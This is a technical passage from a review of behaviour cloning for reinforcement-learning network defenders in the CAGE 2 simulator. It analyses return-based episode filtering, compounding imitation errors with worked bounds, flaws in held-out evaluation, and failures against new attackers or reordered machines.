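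Farooq also describes the filter in two ways. In the method section, it keeps every episode within a fixed margin of the best one, instead of the top 5%. The size of the dataset then depends on the single luckiest episode. If returns are normally distributed, the best of 2,000 is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a margin of one standard deviation would keep only about 15 episodes. A fixed margin could also keep more episodes from one specialist than from the other, which would change their balance in the merged data.

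### How a copy can beat its teacher

A copy that always takes the most common recorded action avoids the random mistakes of a teacher that samples. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that such a copy outperforms a single teacher that usually acts optimally but sometimes picks at random. They also prove that in their setting a copy that samples from its learned probabilities cannot beat its best teacher, because it also reproduces the errors. They tested the idea by training networks on human chess games. Networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always played their most probable move. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers, which Zhang and colleagues link to less diversity in its data.

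Errors in the training data cancel out only if they are inconsistent. Abreu and colleagues trained a language model on statements from 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right. The model got more than 80% right when it always gave its most probable answer, because each expert was wrong in a different way. A specialist defender is a single teacher, so its consistent mistakes do not cancel out.

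Taking the most common action can also misrepresent the teacher when it spreads its probability over several similar actions. Suppose the teacher places each of eight decoys with probability 0.1 and chooses Sleep with probability 0.2. It places a decoy 80% of the time, but Sleep is the single most common action, so the copy would always choose Sleep.

None of this requires supervised learning, because the teacher can also take its most probable action. Farooq's comparison lacks this control. If the PPO specialists sampled their actions in the tests while the forests always took the most common one, some or all of the 23% could come from that difference. A deterministic teacher might do just as well as the copy, without recordings or a second model.

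Noise removal cannot explain why the filtered copy beat the unfiltered one, however. If both were forests of the same kind, both took the most common action, and the unfiltered copy had 20 times as many examples from which to find it. Four comparisons would separate the possible causes, with every copy taking its most common action:

| First defender | Second defender | What the difference measures |
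|---|---|---|
| Teacher, random draws | Teacher, most probable action | The effect of the random draws |
| Teacher, most probable action | Copy of all episodes | Errors in the imitation |
| Copy of all episodes | Copy of a random 5% | The effect of having less data |
| Copy of a random 5% | Copy of the best 5% | The effect of selecting by return |

*ClawTrack* (2026) reports a similar comparison for language models that carry out tasks with software tools. One copy of a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on 5,000 randomly chosen successful runs, and another on the 5,000 runs that scored best for how the work was done. The average task score was 0.285 without this training, 0.326 with the random runs and 0.410 with the selected ones. So selection can help when the number of training runs is the same. But these runs were selected using scores for the steps of the work, while Farooq used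 only the final return, which depends more on luck.

### Luck in the selected episodes

A defender can have a good episode because the attacker wasted time on decoys, because the attacker's exploits happened to be detected at once, or because the ordinary traffic from simulated users caused little confusion. The defender controls none of this, and the copy cannot learn it.

In the extreme case, returns are normally distributed and vary only by luck. The top 5% are then the episodes more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and their average, in standard deviations above the mean, is

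$$\frac{\varphi(1.645)}{0.05} \approx \frac{0.103}{0.05} \approx 2.06$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. With a standard deviation of 22.41, the best 5% of episodes from Farooq and Kunz's b_line specialist would average about −7.5, which looks better than the competition winner. (The real distribution can't be exactly normal, since no return exceeds 0.) Yet a copy trained on these episodes would gain nothing, because the teacher behaved no differently in them than in the others.

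The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. In state $s$, the filtered records contain action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{top}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{top} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{top} \mid s)}$$

where "top" means that the episode ends among the best 5%. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same formula for a related method, which gives the policy a desired return as an input and trains it on all episodes. An action becomes more common in the filtered data only if it raises the chance of a top episode. If returns vary only by luck, the fraction is 1 for every action and nothing changes.

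In practice, the teacher's random action choices will account for some of the variation. Suppose they contribute 10% of the variance, independently of luck. Better choices then contribute an average of 4.6 points in the selected episodes, which is 10% of the 46-point difference. A 23% gain for this specialist would be about 12 points. For selection alone to produce that gain, better choices would have to account for about 27% of the variance. A researcher could roughly estimate the true share by having the teacher always take its most probable action. If its returns vary almost as much as before, most of the variation is probably luck.

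Besides wasting effort, lucky episodes can teach the student bad actions, because the formula favours actions that sometimes lead to an excellent episode, even if they are bad on average. Suppose an attacker has compromised an enterprise server. Remove works 75% of the time and then loses no points, but when it fails, the attacker keeps the server for ten steps, which loses 10 points. Restore always works and always loses 1 point. The teacher uses each action half the time, and the episodes are otherwise identical.

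| Policy | Average points lost |
|---|---|
| Always Restore | 1.00 |
| Teacher, half and half | 1.75 |
| Copy of the best 5%, always Remove | 2.50 |

In all the best episodes, the teacher used Remove and it worked. The failures are missing from the training data, so the copy learns to use Remove every time and does worse than its teacher, however much data it is trained on.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a similar example with three actions that the recorded policy chose equally often. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. A third of the episodes with a reward of exactly 1 came from a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. A copy trained on those episodes gets −0.17 on average, although it could have got 1 every time. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could have produced this set of episodes in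 the real environment, because the gamble wins every time it appears in them.

They also tested Decision Transformer, which takes the desired return as an input, on tasks where the best possible average was 1. It scored −0.02 in the gambling task and 0.80 in Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes moved at random. Their own method scored 1.0 and 0.99 on the same two tasks. It sorts episodes into groups that contain no information about the environment's random outcomes, then uses each group's average return instead of a single episode's return. Cyber defence is closer to Connect Four than to the gambling task, since much of a defender's luck comes from an opponent's choices.

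Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how predictable an environment has to be for return-conditioned learning to be safe. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the copy falls short of the return it aims for by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)T^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest chance, over all states and actions, that a step departs from its predictable outcome, and $\alpha$ is the chance that the recorded policy reaches the desired return. The results for cloning the top few per cent of episodes are essentially the same. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100 steps, the bound is $220{,}000\,\epsilon$, while the highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees something only if $\epsilon$ is below 1 in 2,200. The CAGE 2 simulator is much less predictable, since one exploit in 20 escapes detection. Filtering may still work there, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

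### Recoveries missing from the best episodes

The best episodes are mostly those in which little went wrong, so they contain many examples of keeping a network secure and few of regaining a server from an attacker. A model trained to imitate the policy most needs guidance on recovery after it has made a mistake.

For top-percentage cloning, Brandfonbrener and colleagues require that every state offers some minimum chance of finishing among the best episodes. A serious compromise violates this condition. Under the normal approximation, the b_line specialist's cut-off would be a return of about −17. Two steps of disruption on the operational server lose 22 points, so an episode containing them can't qualify, however well the teacher responded. The copy would therefore have no training examples of the teacher ending such an attack after two or more steps of disruption.

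Recording more episodes doesn't help if the filter discards the extra examples. An emergency that happens in 1% of episodes would appear in about 20 of 2,000, but if it always pushes the return below the cut-off, the filtered set contains none of them. The same applies to the variety that comes from random action choice. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) collects its data with stochastic policies to make behaviour cloning more robust, but a return filter would tend to remove the episodes in which a random action caused trouble and the policy had to deal with it.

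Farooq's results give some evidence that the loss was not serious in his tests. The filtered specialist copies had better means and narrower confidence intervals than their teachers, so disasters apparently did not become more common. His teachers may also have been weak enough that even their best episodes included some smaller compromises. With a stronger teacher, the top 5% of episodes could be almost free of incidents. The copies also faced the same attackers on the same network as their teachers, where they had the least need to recover in ways they hadn't learned.

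Repeating the process is unlikely to fill the gap. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) ran 20 rounds of it on a robot, each time collecting 20 attempts, adding the successful ones to the training data and retraining. The success rate rose at first and then levelled off, plausibly because a situation in which every attempt fails never contributes an example.

Part of the problem is that the filter accepts or rejects whole episodes. If the teacher defends perfectly for 60 steps, loses the operational server and then recovers it skilfully, the filter discards all 100 steps. If an episode scores well by luck, its bad decisions stay in the training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned learning generally cannot combine the good parts of different episodes into a better policy, even with unlimited data. Methods that estimate the value of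 individual actions can, and they outperformed both return conditioning and cloning in most of their benchmark tests.

A filter can also select individual steps. *RynnValue* (2026), another robotics paper, scores how far a task has progressed at each step and keeps the steps that are followed by net progress within a short window. For a network defender, progress could mean fewer machines under the attacker's control. The filter would then keep a successful recovery even if the rest of the episode went badly. But it would need a different rule for quiet periods, because a well-placed decoy that keeps the attacker out produces no measurable progress, and this filter discards every step followed by zero net progress.

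## How the copy's own errors lead it into unfamiliar states

A good teacher's records contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, but the copy makes mistakes of its own. A mistake can leave the defended network in a state that the teacher would have prevented. The copy has few examples of how to act in that state, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

### One wrong action and its consequences

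Suppose the attacker exploits an enterprise server and the simulator detects it. In the records, the teacher nearly always uses Remove at once, but the copy places a decoy on another machine. The damage could then grow like this:

1. The attacker uses the extra step to gain root access, so Remove no longer works on that server.
2. The observation now shows an exploit detected earlier. This pattern is rare in the records because the teacher seldom left an exploit alone. The copy chooses Remove, which followed most exploits in its training data.
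3. Remove fails, but the observation shows the "Remove applied" pattern, just as it would after a success. The copy goes back to placing decoys.
4. The attacker keeps the server, at a loss of one point per step, and moves on to the operational server. The teacher rarely let an attacker get that far, so the copy has hardly any examples of how to respond.

Only the copy's first error happened in a situation that the records cover well. After the failed Remove, the network is in an unfamiliar state, but the observation looks familiar because the records contain the same pattern on servers that the teacher had cleaned. A check for unusual observations would miss the unfamiliar state.

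### The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much such errors can reduce the copy's return. Suppose the teacher is deterministic and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the teacher's steps at which the copy would choose a different action. Over $T$ steps, the copy's expected return can be up to about $\varepsilon T^2$ lower than the teacher's.

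The bound follows from comparing the two policies in the same episode, with the same random events:

1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the copy would choose differently at step $t$ if the teacher had acted until then. The average of these chances over all $T$ steps is $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $\varepsilon T$.
2. Until its first error, the copy has taken the same actions as the teacher and reached the same states. The chance that its first error comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
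3. The chance that it has made an error by any given step is at most the sum of these chances, $\varepsilon T$.
4. Before the first error, the copy loses nothing. From then on it can lose at most one point per step. Its expected loss at each step is therefore at most $\varepsilon T$, and over $T$ steps at most $\varepsilon T^2$.

If errors did not affect later states, as with a spam filter that judges each message separately, the loss would be at most $\varepsilon T$. The extra factor of $T$ appears because one error can cause losses at every remaining step of the episode.

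Early errors matter most. Suppose a copy disagrees with the teacher at the first step in 10% of 100-step episodes but agrees with it on all the states the teacher visits later. Its average error rate is only 0.1%, but if each of these errors loses a point at every step of the episode, the expected loss is 10 points, exactly the bound $\varepsilon T^2$. If the same error rate were spread evenly over the episode, the loss would be 4.9 points. Ross and Bagnell used a three-state environment to show that the bound is tight in general.

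*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the sum for evenly spread errors from which the copy never recovers:

$$T\varepsilon + (T-1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + \dots + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{T-1}$$

Each term is the chance that the first error happens at a particular step, multiplied by the points lost as a result. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum is 37.2 points. If the defender recovers at once, so that each error loses only one point, the expected loss is $T\varepsilon = 1.0$.

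Most errors on a computer network would fall between these extremes. The next table is for a defender that loses one point at the step where it makes an error and at each later step until it recovers. It can then make another error.

| Chance of recovery at each later step | Points lost over 50 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.9 | 37.2 | 401.7 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 28.8 | 226.5 |
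| 10% | 3.8 | 8.4 | 45.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

In every row, the copy agrees with the teacher on 99% of the teacher's states. Even a 10% chance of recovering at each step reduces the 100-step loss by more than three quarters. So being able to recover can matter more than a modest improvement in accuracy.

### Recoverability

A mistake may persist because nobody could repair the damage or because the copy doesn't know how. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, defines a recoverability parameter that helps to separate these cases. It is the most that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher chooses every later action:

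$$\mu = \max_{t,s,a}\,\bigl[\,Q_t(s,\pi_T(s)) - Q_t(s,a)\,\bigr]_+$$

Here $\pi_T(s)$ is the teacher's action in state $s$, and $Q_t(s,a)$ is the action value from step $t$ onwards. The plus sign means a negative difference counts as zero. A small $\mu$ means the teacher could soon repair the effects of any single mistake.

The copy's return equals the teacher's return plus the advantages of the copy's actions in the states it reaches, and no action can lose more than $\mu$. Therefore

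$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{copy}) \le \mu\, T\, \varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ is the share of the copy's own steps at which the teacher would have acted differently.

In the example with a loss of 37.2 points, suppose the teacher could have ended the damage at any step, but the copy kept choosing the wrong action. Then $\mu$ is 1, but the copy disagrees with the teacher on an average of 37.2 of its own 100 steps, even though it disagrees on only 1% of the teacher's steps. The whole loss comes from states in which the copy hasn't learned the right action.

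The CAGE 2 network is probably closer to this case than to one of permanent damage. A good teacher could use Restore to end a disruption of the operational server at the next step, which would limit the loss to about 11 points. If the server stayed disrupted for nearly a whole 100-step episode, the loss would be about 1,000. But the attacker can return after a Restore, and a weak specialist may respond late, so $\mu$ for Farooq and Kunz's teachers could be well above 11.

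### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

In Farooq and Kunz's framework, the copy can be deployed if it performs acceptably on the 20% of pairs kept for testing. But every test pair comes from an episode in which the teacher was acting, so if the copy gets one wrong, the next pair still shows the state that followed the teacher's correct action.

The test would therefore give 99% for every row of the table above. With 4,000 independent test pairs, the standard error would be only 0.16 percentage points, but the result still wouldn't show whether the copy would lose 1.0 points or 37.2.

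Shuffling individual pairs weakens the test further, because pairs from one episode end up in both the training and test sets. The pairs immediately before and after a test pair each have an 80% chance of being in the training set. Except at the ends of episodes, 96% of test pairs therefore have at least one of these neighbours in the training set. While the network is quiet, the neighbour's observation may be identical to the test pair's.

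The same happens in emergencies. If the attacker holds the operational server for 20 steps in one episode, about 16 of the 20 pairs go into the training set and 4 into the test set. A classifier that memorised the 16 might get all 4 right, yet it could fail in the next emergency, when the attacker holds the server along with a different set of machines.

Splitting by episode removes this overlap. The program would put all the pairs from 80% of the episodes in the training set and the remaining pairs in the test set. This gives a fairer estimate of the copy's accuracy in new episodes, but the teacher still controls those episodes, so the test doesn't measure how well the copy acts after its own mistakes.

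### Testing the copy on its own states

The most direct test is to run the copy in the simulator and measure its return, which includes the effects of every error and recovery. Farooq and Kunz did this as well as holding out test data, and *Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning* also uses return to compare its defenders. It is better to test at several episode lengths than at one, because lasting damage is easier to see in longer episodes.

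Return alone doesn't show where the copy went wrong. To find out, the program can also pass each observation in the copy's episodes to the teacher and save the teacher's choice, while carrying out only the copy's action. Comparing the two choices gives an estimate of $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$. If the copy imitates several specialists, the teacher should be the specialist trained against the attacker in that episode. A hundred episodes of 100 steps need 10,000 additional decisions, which would take a single PPO network about three seconds.

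The disagreement rate on the copy's own states is easier to interpret alongside the rate on the teacher's states. If a copy disagrees with the teacher on 1% of the teacher's states but 15% of its own, its errors are leading it into states it handles badly. The program could also compare the rate before and after the first disagreement in each episode. A sharp rise would suggest compounding errors, although some episodes may be harder throughout. If the teacher samples its actions from a probability distribution, two runs of the teacher would also disagree, so the comparison should use its most probable action or the full distribution.

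The simulations used to estimate action values can then distinguish harmless disagreements between the copy and the teacher from harmful ones, although the teacher's own choices may be unreliable in states it rarely visits.

It also helps to measure how many of the copy's observations are absent from the training data. This is easy on the CAGE 2 network, where each observation is a string of 52 binary numbers and a program can search the recorded strings for exact matches. The result should be compared with the same count from new episodes with the teacher in control, since some of those observations will be new as well. A scan on one unimportant office machine is enough to make an observation new, so it would be more informative to count how many machines differ from the closest recorded observation. Neither measure can identify cases where a familiar observation hides an unfamiliar state,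 which can happen when the simulator fails to detect an exploit.

A copy's similarity to its teacher can be a poor guide to how well it performs. Li and colleagues trained small decision trees to play Pong, where a player's score is the points won minus the points lost. A tree trained only on the teacher's games scored −7.6, compared with the teacher's 21.0, even though the researchers rated its fidelity to the teacher as equivalent to that of their own method.

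### A guarantee without the extra factor of $T$

The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound treats the error rate as given, but the error rate itself depends on the recordings. Longer episodes provide more pairs, and a policy that follows the same rule at every step can learn from all of them. Foster and colleagues show that this can remove the additional factor of $T$. For behaviour cloning with log loss and a deterministic teacher, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

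$$J(\pi_T) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

- $J(\pi_T)$ and $J(\hat\pi)$ are the expected returns of the teacher and the copy. The difference between them is called the regret.
- $R$ is the range of the return, from the worst possible episode to the best.
- $|\Pi|$, $n$ and $\delta$ mean the same as in the Hellinger bound: the number of policies the classifier can represent (including the teacher's), the number of recorded episodes and the chance that the guarantee fails.

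The regret is therefore of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$. The usual analysis of cloning gives $RT\log|\Pi|/n$, which is $T$ times larger. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, $R$ equals $T$, so the regret can still grow with episode length, but in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

The proof counts errors by episode instead of by step. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the copy and the teacher disagree at least once in an episode. The copy loses at most $R$ in an episode where they disagree and nothing in the others, so its regret is at most $R\rho$. Both reach the same states until they first disagree, so $\rho$ is the same in the teacher's recorded episodes as in the copy's own. Minimising the log loss over whole episodes makes $\rho$ small once there are enough recorded episodes.

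This is consistent with the worked example. A copy with 99% accuracy and evenly spread errors completes only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of 100-step episodes without an error, so $\rho$ is about 63%. By this standard, it hasn't learned the teacher's policy well. To bring $\rho$ down to 1%, it would need about 99.99% accuracy. It would then lose on average at most one of the 100 possible points, even if it never recovered from an error.

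A researcher who holds out whole episodes can estimate $\rho$ directly as the share of those episodes that contain at least one disagreement. If both policies are deterministic, multiplying this share by $R$ gives an upper limit on the loss. The limit may be very loose because it assumes that every disagreement leads to the largest possible loss, but a limit based on accuracy on shuffled pairs needs an additional factor of $T$.

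The policy has to be shared across steps to keep the horizon out of $|\Pi|$. If the defender had a separate rule for each step, it would have $T$ rules to learn and only one example of each per episode, and $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* allows such policies and gives a bound of order $|S|T^2/n$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. No method that uses only recordings can avoid the $T^2$ growth in that setting.

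### Tests with trained teachers

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with teachers trained by PPO. In Walker2d, a simulated figure must control its joints to walk to the right. They trained the teacher for this task, a network with two layers of 64 units, for 500,000 steps with Stable-Baselines3's default settings. For BeamRider, an Atari game with nine possible actions, they used an existing PPO network that takes the screen as input. They made both teachers deterministic for the recordings. Each copy had the same architecture as its teacher but started from random weights, so it could in principle reproduce the teacher exactly.

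Foster and colleagues varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to keep the teacher's average return at about 1. If errors had compounded as in the worst case, the scaled regret would have grown about tenfold. It hardly changed with episode length in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. They suggest that longer episodes helped in BeamRider because they contained more state-action pairs. A constant scaled regret still means that the loss in unscaled points grows in proportion to episode length.

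In two other tasks, regret increased with the length of the task. In one, a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. In the other, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles, and the increase was slight. Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to teachers that became more complex as the task got longer, which makes $|\Pi|$ larger. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the teacher's weights grew much more in the bracket task than in the car task.

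They also compared loss on held-out teacher episodes with the copy's reward during one training run in Walker2d. With log loss, the two were closely related. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same held-out loss but very different rewards. Held-out log loss may therefore be a useful guide during training if the copy can represent the teacher and receives all the teacher's inputs. But one run of one task doesn't show that held-out log loss can replace a test in the simulator.

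### Teachers that choose at random

If the teacher samples its actions, the copy can disagree with a recorded action even after learning the teacher's probabilities perfectly. Foster and colleagues therefore use a different proof, and the regret falls more slowly. Leaving out constants, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R\log(n)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t,a_t)\bigr)^2\right]$$

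and $V_t(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the teacher keeps acting. With enough episodes, the first term dominates, and halving it takes four times as many. For a deterministic teacher, halving the regret takes only twice as many.

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the teacher's random choices affect its expected return. Choosing at random between two equally good decoys adds nothing to the variance, but sometimes choosing Sleep when the teacher should use Restore may add a lot. So random choices make a teacher harder to copy only to the extent that some of them are better than others.

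$\sigma^2$ can't exceed the variance of the teacher's return. The returns of Farooq and Kunz's b_line specialist had a standard deviation of 22.4 points, so its $\sigma$ over 100 steps is at most about 22.4 points, far below the possible range of about 1,000.

With a random teacher and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of episodes needed for a given regret can again grow with $T^2$ in the worst case, even if the copy uses one policy for every step. It grows only in proportion to $T$ if no single action can change the teacher's expected return by more than a fixed amount in either direction. This requirement is stricter than the recoverability condition above because it also covers actions that are better than the teacher's.

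### Where the guarantee fails

**The copy cannot represent the teacher.** A classifier too small to match the teacher will get some situations wrong however much data it receives. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can then grow with the horizon again. Suppose the best policy the classifier could represent has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 from the teacher over whole episodes. Cloning with log loss may instead select a policy whose distance is of order $0.001 \times T$, or about 0.1 for 100 steps.

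Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that sums a separate loss for each step has this weakness. They describe another estimator that avoids it, but it is impractical because it requires solving a nested optimisation problem. The results can be even worse if a model gives some of the teacher's actions a probability of exactly zero, since a single such action makes the log loss infinite. A decision tree gives zero probability to any action missing from a leaf. Smoothing the probabilities prevents the infinite loss, but errors can still grow with the horizon.

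*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides a copy's shortfall into three parts. Optimisation error arises because training does not find the best available policy, finite-sample error because there are too few recordings, and misspecification error because no available policy matches the teacher. More computation can reduce optimisation error and more recordings can reduce finite-sample error, but neither can remove misspecification error.

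They argue that a copy that can't avoid every mistake needs to act in the environment to find out which mistakes do the most harm. A simulated humanoid, for example, may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there. A network defender could have the opposite difficulty. Suppose a teacher leaves a compromised office machine alone for a few steps while it places decoys, then restores the machine just before the attacker moves on. A small copy might learn to wait but miss the moment to use Restore. That copy would do better to restore the machine immediately than to imitate the teacher's plan, but the recordings contain no evidence of this.

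The copy lacks some of the teacher's inputs, which can cause failures that look like compounding errors. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used technique in which a robot predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before using its cameras again. A common explanation for the technique's success is that fewer decisions give errors less chance to compound. The researchers trained robot controllers that received only the two most recent camera frames. The robot generally did best when it looked again after every action if the demonstrator had used only the current state. If the demonstrator had relied on memory, carrying out longer sequences helped.

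On a furniture-assembly task, Zeng and colleagues also reduced compounding errors directly by having the demonstrator correct the robot in states the robot had reached. These corrections affected the best sequence length much less than changing the type of demonstrator did. Longer sequences no longer helped once the robot received enough past frames. It would therefore be worth testing a network defender that receives past observations before blaming a poor return on compounding errors. The extra inputs may create a copycat problem, so this test also has to measure return.

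About 200 training episodes are too few for this theorem, like the Hellinger bound, to provide any assurance for the copy. With $\delta = 0.05$, the deterministic bound would be smaller than $R$ only if the classifier had at most about 31 bits of adjustable information, which is less than a single 32-bit weight.

When actions are continuous, counting disagreements between the copy and its teacher is useless, because a copy that chooses a steering angle, for example, will almost never match the teacher's angle exactly. Small differences can also grow as they affect later states. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) summarises work by Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) showing that log loss and classification error cannot guarantee good imitation of a deterministic teacher with continuous actions. Failure is not inevitable, since Walker2d also has continuous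 actions and caused no such trouble. The problem doesn't affect the CAGE 2 defenders, which choose from 145 distinct actions.

### How far the guarantee covers the defender copies

Copies of a single specialist come closer to meeting the conditions than copies of several.

| Condition | Copy of one specialist | Copy of several specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct actions | Yes | Yes |
| The same policy at every step | Yes | Yes |
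| All of the teacher's inputs | Probably | No, the attacker's identity is missing |
| Classifier can represent the teacher | Depends on its size | Not where the specialists disagree |
| Enough episodes for the theorem | No | No |

The most serious problem for merged copies is that they aren't told which specialist they are imitating. Each recorded episode follows one specialist throughout, but a copy without memory can switch between specialists at every step. Even a very large classifier can do this, so it can still make the errors that Rohatgi and colleagues describe.

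The training method also matters. Farooq and Kunz's neural network and VAE-V minimise log loss with an added penalty, but their support vector machine and Farooq's random forests do not. Foster and colleagues show that minimising ordinary classification error gives a similar guarantee for deterministic policies if the copy matches every recorded action. That guarantee no longer holds if the copy fails to match some rows, which is unavoidable when identical observations have different labels.

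Farooq's filtered copies are further from the theorem's conditions because they learn from the best 5% of episodes, which are selected partly by luck and are not a random sample of the teacher's behaviour. Zeng and colleagues suspect a similar effect in robotics, where the demonstrations left after discarding failed attempts may no longer match any policy that acts on the current state alone.

The published returns provide a rough check on whether errors compounded in practice. In the worked example, doubling the episode from 50 to 100 steps doubles the loss if the defender recovers at once and multiplies it by 3.4 if it never recovers. In the published results, the merged neural network's loss relative to an error-free selector grew from 3.4 points over 50 steps to 5.4 over 100, a factor of 1.6. The support vector machine's loss grew from 4.0 to 12.3 points, a factor of 3.1.

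These factors are too uncertain to show which pattern the copies follow, because the gaps have standard errors of about 2 points over 50 steps and 4 to 5 over 100. The gaps do show that neither copy usually lost control of the operational server when its specialist would have kept it, since every step of disruption loses at least 10 points. Testing the same copies for 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, with about 1,000 episodes at each length, would give a much better estimate of how their losses grow.

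## Attackers and networks that the records do not contain

Even a perfect copy of the teacher can fail when the attacker or the network changes, because the teacher would fail too. When the copy fails because of its own drift, the teacher would still have responded well. Running both policies under the new conditions separates the two problems. The drop in the teacher's return measures the loss caused by the change, and the gap between the teacher's return and the copy's measures the further loss caused by imitation.

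More recordings can help when a change only makes rare observations more common, but not when the right action for an observation has changed, because every new recording will still show the old action.

### New attackers

Wolk and colleagues tested their six competition defenders against an attacker that none had faced in training. Unless its latest exploit failed, the ordinary Meander attacker never returns to a machine it has exploited, even one the defender has since cleaned. The new version, RandomMeander, may exploit any machine it has found. It wastes turns on machines it already controls, so even a defender that does nothing loses fewer points to it, but most of the trained defenders lost more points to it than to Meander. The table gives mean returns over 100 steps.

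| Defender | Against Meander | Against RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 |
| Fixed rule that only uses Restore | −192.62 | −175.22 |
| Vote of 37 PPO networks | −19.45 | −26.83 |
| Single PPO network | −22.82 | −37.54 |
| Two-level PPO (one policy picks the action, another the target) | −57.89 | −42.08 |

The other three trained defenders lost between 2.6 and 6.5 points. A likely reason is that RandomMeander re-enters machines the defender has cleaned. Against Meander, a defender could safely ignore a cleaned machine, and a copy trained on a Meander specialist's records would learn the same habit.

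In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) used reinforcement learning to train much stronger attackers to beat particular defenders. One of these defenders was the CAGE 2 competition winner, which chooses between specialists. The two scripted attackers never disrupted the operational server against it, but a trained attacker with exactly the same abilities and a new strategy did so in about two thirds of all steps.

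KEEP, a defender that receives the network as a graph, never lost the server to an attacker with the original abilities. Potteiger and colleagues then let the attacker flood machines with traffic and use a stealthy exploit that the simulator detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. They trained a new attacker for each set of abilities and later retrained KEEP against it.

| Attacker's abilities | KEEP's return before retraining | After retraining |
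|---|---|---|
| Original | −42.1 | −35.9 |
| With flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 |
| With the stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 |
| With both | −894.1 | −39.7 |

Retraining made KEEP's returns against b_line and Meander slightly worse, by 2 to 10 points. But KEEP apparently faced the same attackers in these tests as in retraining, so the results don't show whether it would withstand a new one.

The stealthy exploit changes the right response without changing the observation. Suppose the attacker has exploited a certain machine in 10% of cases, and the machine looks quiet unless the exploit is detected. If 95% of exploits are detected, a quiet-looking machine is compromised about 0.6% of the time, compared with about 9% if only 10% are detected. Leaving quiet machines alone was a reasonable policy for a teacher trained against the old exploit, and its records contain nothing that would correct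 this policy for the stealthy one. Farooq and Kunz propose training a new specialist against each new attacker, recording its behaviour and fitting the copy again. Someone must first notice the attacker and reproduce it in the simulator.

### Inputs and actions tied to fixed positions

The standard CAGE 2 observation describes each machine with four of its 52 numbers, always in the same place, and each action number always refers to the same machine. Suppose the operational server and an office machine swap places in the observation. An exploit on the server now appears in the numbers that used to describe the office machine. If the action list keeps its old order, the copied policy sends its response to the office machine and leaves the server compromised. If the action list changes too, the response reaches the server but is one meant for a minor incident. The program reports no error in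 either case, because the input is still 52 valid binary numbers.

*General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (Ramamurthy and Dhir, 2025) tested PPO specialists of the kind that won the competition after shuffling the order of the machines and changing nothing else. Mean return over 100 steps fell from −13.23 to −699.13 against b_line and from −16.28 to −520.54 against Meander. These returns are about as bad as those Wolk and colleagues report for choosing every action at random, which are −726.92 and −566.41 respectively.

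A policy is immune to shuffling if, for every reordering $\sigma$ of the machines,

$$\pi(\sigma a \mid \sigma o) = \pi(a \mid o)$$

Reordering the machines in the observation reorders the action probabilities in the same way and has no other effect. A copy that gives each machine a fixed position in its input could learn this only from examples of many orderings, and 13 machines can be ordered in about 6.2 billion ways. A researcher could create some of these examples by applying the same shuffle to the observation and the action in each recorded pair. But the 52 numbers don't include a machine's role, so after shuffling, the copy could no longer tell the operational server from an office machine unless the role were added to the input.

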